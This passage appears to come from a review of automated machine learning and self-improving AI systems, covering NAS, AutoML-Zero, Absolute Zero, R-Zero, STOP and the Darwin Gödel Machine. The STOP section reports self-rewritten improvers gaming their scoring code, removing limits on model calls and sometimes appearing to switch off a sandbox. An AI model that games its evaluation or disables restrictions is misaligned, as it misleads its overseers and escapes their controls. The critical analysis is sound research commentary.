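where Accₘ is the average accuracy of the method's designs and Accᵣ that of the random ones. In 13 of the 40 combinations, RI was negative, so the search did worse than no search at all. Only one method, PDARTS, beat the random average on all five datasets.

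Yang and colleagues then held the search constant and varied the training recipe. On CIFAR-10, switching from the simplest recipe to the most elaborate raised the accuracy of random designs by more than 3 percentage points, whereas the best search method had gained 0.69. The best of eight random designs, trained with the best recipe, reached 98.15 percent, a quarter of a point below the record. Replacing the DARTS operations with deliberately worse ones lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the human-designed structure around the operations mattered more than the operations the search chose.

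They also trained 214 random DARTS designs, whose accuracy ranged only from 96.18 to 97.56 percent. But the worst design makes about 57 percent more errors than the best, so a search could still find better designs. Noise makes those designs hard to identify. Retraining the same design from a different random start changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39, which is enough to change the designs' rankings.

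Human steering was also hard to trace. Li and Talwalkar found that none of the 12 papers they examined from major conferences could be reproduced exactly. Two didn't document how their final networks were tuned. Checking has required less computing since *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022), which lets researchers simulate a search on an ordinary processor, using stored or estimated results.

### AutoML-Zero

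When experts have filled a search space with good designs, one way to leave more of the work to the search is to remove the parts they supplied. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve whole learning algorithms from 65 basic operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. They allowed only operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

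Each candidate is a program with three parts. Setup runs once, Predict produces an answer for an example, and Learn receives the correct answer and may change the program's memory. All three start empty. The search picks ten programs at random, copies the best, changes an instruction or two in the copy, and removes the oldest program from the population.

Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one program in ten million in this search space was as good as the standard method, and evolution found such programs five times as efficiently as random search. As the tasks got harder, evolution's advantage grew, and random search soon stopped finding any.

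In AutoML-Zero, evolutionary search rediscovered backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. The team generated data with small neural networks and required one program to work on many such tasks, so that it could not memorise the weights. The search had more human guidance than the name AutoML-Zero suggests, because for this experiment the team also allowed only operations that a two-layer network needs and fixed the length of each part of the program to match a known solution.

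A second experiment removed those restrictions. Algorithms could use 58 operations in Predict and Learn, and had to distinguish between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm beat a two-layer network on pairs it had not seen. The best one scored 84.06 percent in the final test, compared with 82.22 percent for the two-layer network. It had evolved several techniques that researchers also use, such as adding noise to the inputs and combining the weights from all its training steps. It also outperformed the two-layer network on three other image datasets.

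People still supplied quite a lot:

- the tasks, and the accuracy score
- the 65 operations
- the division into Setup, Predict and Learn, with one example at a time
- small versions of the tasks, a check for duplicate programs and other tricks that made the search fast enough
- the final tuning of the winning program's constants

The tuning itself required manual work. Evolution sometimes set a quantity such as the learning rate with a formula that happened to give a good value on the training tasks but would fail elsewhere. Someone had to find that line and replace it with a constant. The evolved programs also had no loops, so the search could not practically build the deep convolutional networks that had dominated image recognition for years. The search's result beat a two-layer network, a very old design by 2020.

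Real and colleagues also started evolution from the rediscovered network and allowed only a few passes through the training data. In all 30 runs, evolution produced a learning rate that shrinks over time. With ten times as many passes, it did so in only 3 of 30 runs. Nobody had put the technique in, but the conditions people chose largely determined whether it appeared.

### A learning rule found by machine

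By 2025 a learning rule discovered by a program could beat the best handwritten ones. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that they had many agents play Atari games while a second network determined how each agent was updated. A program adjusted the second network so that the agents it updated earned more points. The researchers then froze this network and used it as the learning rule for new agents. It outperformed existing rules, including MuZero's, on the 57 Atari games, and it also did very well on sets of games that had not been used to discover it.

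The team gave some of the agents' predictions no meaning in advance, and the search determined how the rule used them. The team fixed the kinds of prediction an agent could make, the design of both networks, the method for adjusting the second network, and the games with their scores. Their choice of games mattered because a larger and more varied set produced a better rule. The result was stronger than AutoML-Zero's, but the search also had the advantage of starting with deep networks, a mature theory of reinforcement learning and far more computing power.

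### ASI-Evolve

In the newest systems, a language model usually proposes the changes. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, apply this approach, familiar from AlphaEvolve, to AI research itself. In each round the model reads some notes and earlier results, writes a new program and explains the idea behind it. The system runs an evaluation that people specified, and another component turns the logs into a short report for later rounds. The system worked on three problems:

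| Problem | Starting point | Supplied knowledge | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network architecture | DeltaNet, an efficient alternative to the standard design for language models | About 150 notes from 100 papers | 52.01 average on 14 tests, against 51.04 |
| Cleaning training text | Nemotron-CC, an existing collection | Quality problems found in samples | 44.13 average on 18 tests, against 40.17 |
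| Reinforcement learning rule | GRPO, a standard rule for training language models | 10 papers published after GRPO | 31.67% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, against 20.00% |

The architecture search ran for 1,773 rounds and produced 105 designs that beat DeltaNet in medium-sized tests. The team trained five of these at a larger scale. The best one's gain over DeltaNet was almost three times that of Mamba2, a well-known human design. However, the search had used eight of the 14 tests to choose its designs. That design gained 1.52 points on those eight tests but only 0.25 on the other six. A different design gained 0.66 on those six, so the improvement is real but smaller than the headline result.

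Xu and colleagues also traced where the ideas came from. Of all the designs, 51.7 percent drew on the notes from human papers, 38.2 percent drew on the system's own earlier results, and 10.1 percent were new. Among the 105 successful designs, the shares were about 49, 45 and 6.6 percent. The earlier results can also draw on the notes, so the true human share is probably higher. But earlier results accounted for a larger share of the successes than of all designs, so the system was learning which ideas worked.

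In the reinforcement learning experiment, the system had read ten papers on improving GRPO, but the results table compares its new rules only with GRPO, not with the methods from those papers. We therefore can't tell whether the system improved on those methods or combined them.

### The Hyper Algorithm Design Agent

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can edit its own instructions. The system develops a learnable optimizer, described in the subtitle as evolved "from Zero". An optimizer of this kind looks for the lowest point of a function without seeing its formula, using an evolutionary search and a small neural network that adjusts the search's settings as it runs. One language-model agent, the task agent, edits the optimizer's code. The hyper agent rewrites the task agent's instructions and can also rewrite its own.

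The score is how far the optimizer gets from the starting value toward the best possible value, as a fraction of the total distance, so 1 is perfect.

| Optimizer | Average score on 16 test functions |
|---|---|
| CMA-ES, the weakest of the nine comparison methods | 0.8342 |
| The "zero" starting point | 0.8831 |
| GLEET, the best comparison method | 0.8942 |
| Result after 100 steps | 0.9674 |

The starting point was already the second best of the nine methods, so "zero" understates it. Yu and colleagues report an improvement of 121.7 percent over GLEET, but they measure from the weakest method, CMA-ES. The new optimizer beats CMA-ES by 0.133, which is about 122 percent more than GLEET's lead of 0.060 over CMA-ES. The new optimizer's score is 8 percent higher than GLEET's, but that figure somewhat understates the result because GLEET was already close to the maximum. The distance left to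 a perfect score fell by a large amount, 69 percent.

People fixed the test functions, the scoring, the main loop and the rule for choosing which version to build on. The hyper agent's first instructions barred it from changing the files that contained these parts. They also included a list of algorithms to try, such as CMA-ES and SHADE, and a warning that in earlier experiments the task agent had made only small adjustments, leaving scores flat for more than 20 generations. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had presumably been trained on much of the published work on optimizers. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that the new optimizer's advantage depends on how well it suits the test functions people chose.

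The hyper agent expanded the task agent's instructions from a few generic lines to several pages, including working code for a new algorithm. It changed its own instructions much less, mainly adding rules to reject minor adjustments and to check what the task agent had actually changed. Just after one of these edits to its own instructions, at step 63, the score on the quicker tests used during the run rose from 0.918 to 0.971.

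The self-editing step also gave the task agent two new ideas to try, including adding a local search, so the gain may not have come from the self-editing. In the ablations, forbidding changes to the small neural network reduced the final score to 0.9039, and starting from a different search method reduced it to 0.9421. Runs with four other language models scored between 0.952 and 0.962. None of the ablations froze the hyper agent's own instructions while leaving everything else editable, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from letting the system change how it improves.

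## Language models trained on their own output

The Hyper Algorithm Design Agent rewrote the instructions around its language model, but the model itself stayed the same. Other systems train the model on text that it has written. The model writes answers, and sometimes the questions too. Each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing before this loop begins, so it is much harder to say what the loop added than it is for AlphaZero, which started from random numbers.

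### From answer keys to self-grading

In STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, people must supply questions and their correct answers. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. Chen and colleagues note that filtering by the final answer lets through lucky guesses with bad reasoning.

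*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) dropped the use of known correct answers. According to *Dr. Zero* (2026), the model judges its own outputs, and these judgments become the preference data for the next round of training. If training also makes the model a better judge, each round improves the training signal for the next. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted example of a genuinely recursive training loop, and also the origin of the typical failure of such loops.

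Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. In GRPO, a common version, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. So someone has to find questions that the model can answer some of the time, and keep finding harder ones as it improves.

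### Absolute Zero: Python as the referee

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave that job to the model. All its tasks concern short Python programs, and each hides one part of a program, its input and its output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A round works like this:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write a different one.
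2. Python runs the proposed program. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The same model tries to solve the accepted tasks, and Python checks the answers.
4. A correct answer earns 1. A proposed task earns nothing if the model always or never solves it, and otherwise earns 1 minus the success rate.
5. Training updates the model in both roles.

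A task earns a reward of 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if the model solves it in six. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the model can still occasionally solve. The loop started from a single program, which returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without one.

The result was tested on standard coding and mathematics problems that were not used in training. The last column below shows the best comparison model that started from the same base and trained on problems chosen by people.

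| Starting model | Before training | Absolute Zero | Best with human-chosen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama is one from Meta. The headline score of 50.4 beats the previous best of 48.6, but those two models started from different base models. Human-chosen problems worked better on two of the three base models. Still, the coder model's 15.2-point gain in mathematics is impressive because it trained only on Python puzzles.

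Training the model to write tasks accounted for a small part of its improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained the first model in the table only to solve tasks, it still scored 45.4, keeping 5.6 of the 7 points it had gained with both kinds of training.

The researchers also list ideas that they tried and dropped, a kind of human steering that usually goes unrecorded. In one, the model had to write programs that built on its earlier programs, so that the tasks would get harder, but it often wrote a program that simply returned the earlier program's result. In another, they removed comments from the code to make the puzzles harder, and performance fell significantly, perhaps because the comments had contained useful hints.

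### R-Zero: a vote as the referee

Python can't check the answer to most questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a vote. They make two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger earns

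r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Five matching answers out of ten earn the full point, and nine earn only 0.2. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, a filter keeps those with three to seven matching answers, and the Solver trains to give the majority answer. Nobody checks whether that answer is true.

| Starting model | Before | Solver trained, Challenger untrained | Full R-Zero |
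|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B (built on Llama) | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B (built on Llama) | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

These figures are averages over seven mathematics tests. Training the Challenger accounts for about two-thirds of the gain on Qwen3-4B but only a third on Qwen3-8B. Training the 4B model on human-labelled problems gave about the same score as R-Zero. Training with R-Zero and then on the labelled problems gave scores up to 2.35 points higher than training on the labelled problems alone.

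### What "zero data" leaves in

The "zero" refers to questions and answers written for this stage of training. Quite a lot else still comes from people:

| Part | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | A model pretrained largely on human text and code | The same |
| Evaluator | The Python interpreter | Majority vote |
| Kind of task | Three puzzles about programs | Mathematics questions |
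| Instructions | Detailed templates for each task and role | A prompt to act as "an expert competition-math problem setter" |
| What makes a good task | The formula 1 − success rate | The formula above, the repetition penalty and the 3-to-7 filter |

The ablations suggest that some of these parts matter much more than others. The R-Zero prompt lists the fields of mathematics to cover and specifies questions that fewer than 30 percent of advanced high-school students could solve. When Huang and colleagues removed the instruction to write mathematics, average mathematics scores changed by about half a point or less. Removing the filter lowered the 4B model's average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7, almost back to the 26.3 it scored before any training.

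The pretrained model probably matters most. The Absolute Zero recipe added 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points to Qwen coder models of increasing size, but only 3.2 to Llama. *LongZero* (2026) describes later extensions of the zero-data approach to games and agents, and *Dr. Zero* applies it to agents that use search. These extensions also begin with a pretrained model.

### New abilities, or better access to old ones

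If the starting model matters so much, perhaps the training only brings out what was already there. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this a month before *Absolute Zero* appeared, and the two papers share several authors. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A made-up example with two problems shows why k matters:

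| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B at all.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the untrained ones caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the untrained models' results. The researchers read an untrained model's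 reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one test, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, did raise scores at every k. So a small model can acquire new abilities, but in this experiment it got them from the stronger model.

This result may not apply to Absolute Zero or R-Zero, because Yue and colleagues studied models trained on human-chosen problems. They also left open whether much longer training would overtake the base model. On long tasks, it is also harder to distinguish a new ability from an old one. Suppose a task has five steps and a model gets each right 10 percent of the time. It will finish the task about once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90 percent, it will finish 59 percent of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes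 its ability to do the whole task is new.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that training can take a model beyond its base if the problems form a suitable curriculum. Absolute Zero and R-Zero both try to build such a curriculum. Measuring their pass@k at large k would directly test whether they take models beyond their base.

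### Training on random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct, and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The correct answer, using a single training problem | 26.0 |
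| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards appeared to improve the model almost three-quarters as much as correct ones, but part of the gain was probably an artefact of a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that training should at least improve a model more than better prompting does. According to Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a commentary on the study, the starting score should have been about 64.3 percent instead of 49.4. Zhao and colleagues independently measured 64.2 for the same model. From the higher starting score, random rewards add only 6.5 points and correct ones 14.2, so the gain from random rewards is smaller but still puzzling.

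*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations:

- **The training rule has a bias.** This is the explanation that Shao and colleagues give. GRPO limits how far one update can change the probability of each piece of text, commonly to 20 percent either way. If the model already writes something 90 percent of the time, the limit never stops a rise, because the probability can't go above 100 percent, but it does stop a fall at 72. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce existing habits. For this model, one of those habits was reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help.
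- **The model had seen the test.** Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of them, against 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- **The model was simply strong enough.** On this view the bias in the training rule is too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

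The studies used different prompts, settings and models, so *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. A later experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, so the wording of the prompt mattered even though the rewards carried no information.

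These findings make R-Zero in particular harder to interpret. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert's early account of the *Spurious Rewards* experiments on Interconnects, reports gains of 24.6 points for correct rewards, 23.2 for majority votes and 15.8 for random ones. A majority vote can therefore produce a large gain, much of which may not depend on the vote being right. The ablations of R-Zero and Absolute Zero don't include a run with random rewards, which would be the best way to test this.

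### Ranking the evaluators

Chen and colleagues draw a general lesson from such cases. Every self-improvement loop, they write, is a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". The reason is that if no person looks at each output, the evaluator has to stand in for one. They rank the stand-ins by reliability:

| Evaluator | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker | Covers only what people can state formally |
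| Execution feedback | Running code, tests, benchmarks | A program can pass its tests and still be wrong |
| Learned judge | A model trained or prompted to grade | No better than the judge's own competence |
| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement among its answers | Easiest to game |

Absolute Zero belongs in the second row and R-Zero in the last. A self-rewarding model falls somewhere between the last two rows, because it judges its own output.

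Chen and colleagues also observe that the strongest demonstrated improvement comes from loops near the top of this ranking. They present this as a qualitative pattern across the papers they surveyed, not a measured law, and at least one result doesn't fit it. In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on mathematics for all four starting models, by 3.5 points on Qwen3-4B, despite its weaker evaluator. R-Zero had the advantage of training directly on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evaluators. But it suggests that the ranking is a better guide to how long people can trust a loop than to its score after a few rounds.

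A strong evaluator isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which models learned to code with a reliable pass-or-fail reward. Accuracy rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero.

The ranking also does not cover the choice of what to work on. A proof checker is better than most people at spotting a gap in a proof, but it does not test whether the theorem was worth proving.

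### When a loop confirms its own mistakes

Suppose six of a Solver's ten answers to a question are 12 and four are 15, and 15 is correct. R-Zero rewards the six answers of 12, and next time perhaps eight answers will be 12. The model has only become more confident in a mistake, although the greater agreement looks like progress. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. It arises when the same model produces and evaluates the answers, because its evaluations then share the errors in its answers.

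Huang and colleagues tracked this in R-Zero by having a stronger model, Gemini, check the majority answers. They also tried a version in which a single model both set and solved the problems. Both versions started from Qwen3-4B, which scored 42.6.

| Training steps | Score, two models | Majority answers correct | Score, one model | Majority answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
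| 30 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

As the questions got harder, the labels chosen by vote became less reliable, and scores eventually fell. The single-model version began to decline sooner than the two-model version. Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because the two-model version was still improving when half its labels were wrong, while a much smaller model began to decline when 71 percent of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on data it generated also narrows the range of its output.

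That would fit a 2024 result from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer kinds of text and degenerate. The questions can also become less varied if the model writing them keeps producing a few types that reliably earn the reward. R-Zero penalizes repetition to prevent this, and removing the penalty lowered performance by 3.3 points.

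Some researchers have tried to improve the evaluator too. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves alongside the Challenger and Solver. This could keep the judge from falling behind them, but a judge that learns inside the loop could also pick up the loop's errors.

A small amount of outside information may make a large difference. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new content per round fell by 55 percent, and the models mostly rephrased themselves, but a single outside check in the third round raised it again. Developers can add human data or outside checks whenever they like, so few systems need to run entirely on their own output. The minimum amount of outside information needed is still unknown.

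## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

A system built on a language model can be improved by retraining the model or by changing the scaffold around it, which determines much of what the system can do. Since 2023, researchers have let language models rewrite the scaffold while the model stays frozen. Ren and colleagues note that such changes are usually faster than retraining and easier to reverse. Because a program that rewrites code is also code, it can be told to rewrite itself.

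### STOP: an improver that takes itself as input

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program called the seed improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores code, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

L is the language model, and û, the "meta-utility", is the average score of the solutions an improver produces for a set of tasks. Each version of the improver therefore searches for a next version whose solutions to those tasks score higher on average. In the notation of the first section, the target X and the improver I are the same program.

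The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string had a label indicating whether an unknown subset of its bits contained an odd number of ones. A few labels were wrong, and the solution had to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, results on new puzzles improved over the first one to three rounds. With GPT-3.5 they got worse on average, and only 12 percent of runs gained at least 3 percent. Results also declined with Mixtral, an open model. The loop was the same for all three models, so whether it improved results depended on which model people chose.

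Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better improvers, after four rounds on the bit puzzle, and compared it with the seed improver on five other tasks:

| Task | Seed improver | Self-improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying random logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Splitting a network in two (maxcut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
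| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

This is close to the first section's direct test of a better improver. The new version did better on every task, though only slightly on the last. GPT-4 had mostly rebuilt the improver around well-known search methods, such as keeping a short list of the best versions so far or breeding new versions from old ones.

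Some rewritten improvers also exploited loopholes. One returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of over 1,000 percent. Others dropped the limits on how often they could call the model, and the loop kept them because they scored better. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed rewrites, 0.42 percent of GPT-4's appeared to switch off a safety restriction called a sandbox, and a written warning did not reduce the rate. To preserve the limits on model calls, Zelikman and colleagues moved them from the improver's own prompt to the description of the scoring function, much as Lenat had moved part of Eurisko to where the program could not modify it.

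"Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)" states that "this is not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model never changed. It also expresses doubt that STOP's scaffolds were better than those experts build by hand.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the same idea to complete coding agents, which can read, write and run code in a large project. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but this system replaces proofs with tests and keeps a growing population of agents, as an evolutionary algorithm does. It works like this:

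1. The archive starts with one simple agent. It has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files.
2. The program picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and a log of the parent failing at a task. It then describes one new feature that would make the agent better in general.
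4. The parent receives this description as a programming job and carries it out on its own code. The result is a child.
5. The program tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it faces 50 more, and the most promising agents face a further 140.
6. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

(The numbers in step 5 are for SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks.) In step 2, each agent's chance of selection is proportional to

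w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is its score and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half its tasks but already has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30 percent but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. This gives weaker agents a chance to lead somewhere.

SWE-bench uses real problems from open-source Python projects and checks solutions with hidden tests. Polyglot uses smaller exercises in six programming languages. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark. The SWE-bench result was comparable to that of the best open-source agent whose score the benchmark's organisers had checked, but below those of the best closed agents. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and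 cost roughly $22,000.

The agents had learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage of text, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best. About half of the children in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, a high rate for such large changes. Eurisko's changes to long pieces of code had nearly always failed. A language model is trained on a lot of working code, which is why a much larger share of its changes make sense.

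### What the gain depended on

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with parts removed. The Polyglot figures here are for the smaller set of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
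| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the fourth row's version, agents are still improved, but the improved agents are never used to make further improvements. That version kept 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, so most of the gain did not depend on agents rewriting themselves. Letting them do so added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, which is still a lot. The comparison is not at equal cost, since the full system's SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as this version's. Scores from three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance alone probably does not explain the 10-point difference.

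Without the archive, nearly all the gain disappeared. If an agent damaged itself, it was still the only one available to make the next change. Humans devised the archive, and the system could not alter it.

The final agents also had to work with models they had not used during the search:

| Agent evolved on | Tested with | Starting agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
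| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models, and the SWE-bench results support this well. The starting agent did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its crude scaffold was limiting the newer model. On Polyglot, the benefit almost disappeared. The best agent from the Polyglot search, which used o3-mini for testing, scored 30.7 percent after 80 rounds. People got a higher score, 32.0 percent, by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the unmodified starting agent.

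Transfer between the benchmarks was just as uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench.

### A handwritten prompt with the hidden tests in it

The system could rewrite its agents' tools, prompts and workflow. It could not change:

- the language models
- the benchmarks and the stages of testing
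- the archive and the rule for choosing parents
- the diagnosis in step 3, including the prompt that told o1 what to look for

o1 analysed each parent's logs, following a prompt that the researchers wrote. The prompt is easy to miss because the main account of the method describes each parent as analysing its own logs. It includes a description of how the agent's code is organised, a request for general tools instead of fixes for one project, and a warning against loops that might never end. The Polyglot version adds a passage on how to nest the fields in a tool's definition. The researchers presumably added such specific advice because of mistakes in earlier trials, in which case it is human steering that became part of the design.

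The prompt also included SWE-bench's hidden tests for the failed task and their results. The agents had no access to these tests while working, but the model that advised on their next version did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could have led to agents with the answers written into their code. They checked the logs and the changes by hand and found none, and the good transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot makes it unlikely. Even so, the 50 percent score comes from tasks that guided the search. The Polyglot results give an idea of how much this matters. The gain was 24 points on the tasks used during the search but 16.5 on the full benchmark, most of which was new to the agent.

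In *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, Li, Li and Li (2026) reanalysed the published results without running the system again. They divide the work into a human "zero-to-one" part, which includes the first agent, its tools, the benchmarks and the archive, and an AI "one-to-N" part, in which the agents inspect their logs, propose changes and produce successors. The division is sensible, but they credit the parent agents with the diagnosis and leave out the prompt. Their emphasis on the agents' own programming is better supported. Two agents received the same general goal of editing files more precisely, but one ended up solving 23.3 percent of its tasks and the other 40.5 percent.

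### Moving the system to another job

A better coding agent is also better at rewriting its own code, since both tasks are programming. This no longer holds if the agent's job is to review papers or write poetry. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026), a follow-up also led by Jenny Zhang, measured what happens in such cases. Its results are the best available evidence of how much the original system depended on its handwritten prompt.

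The system had two new tasks. One was to read AI research papers and predict whether a leading conference had accepted them. The other was to write a reward function, a formula that gives points for behavior, to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible.

One version kept the original prompt, which refers to coding ability and GitHub issues. The researchers rewrote the prompt by hand for a second version. The third, the hyperagent, combines the part that does the job and the part that makes the changes in one program, which may edit both. Its initial instruction was little more than to modify any part of the code. The table gives the median of five runs for each version.

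| Version | Paper review | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original system | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Original system with a hand-customised prompt | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagent whose improver stays frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Rewriting one prompt took the original system from complete failure to respectable results on both jobs. Apart from a slot for a task description, the new prompt contains nothing about judging papers or training robots. It consists mainly of a statement that there is now a separate task agent, that agent's code and results, and a request for an improvement to either. Since a few paragraphs of human work had this effect, the length of a contribution is a poor guide to its importance.

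The paper-review figures exaggerate the effect. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it did not give its answers in the required form, and Zhang and colleagues say that part of the early gain came simply from learning to do so. One agent that accepted 99 percent of the papers was right 49 percent of the time, so guessing would score about 0.5. The hand-customised system scored about 0.09 above that level and the hyperagent about 0.21 above it, and the rest of each system's gain from zero came from formatting.

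The hyperagent's lead over the hand-customised system was not statistically significant on either job. On paper review, the 95 percent confidence intervals were 0.590 to 0.750 for the hyperagent and 0.570 to 0.650 for the hand-customised system. With only five runs each, a moderate advantage would be hard to detect, so the hyperagent may be better. But the experiment shows only that a system that edits its own improvement procedure can do about as well as one whose procedure people adapted by hand. This is still impressive, because the system took over engineering that had previously needed a person for each new field.

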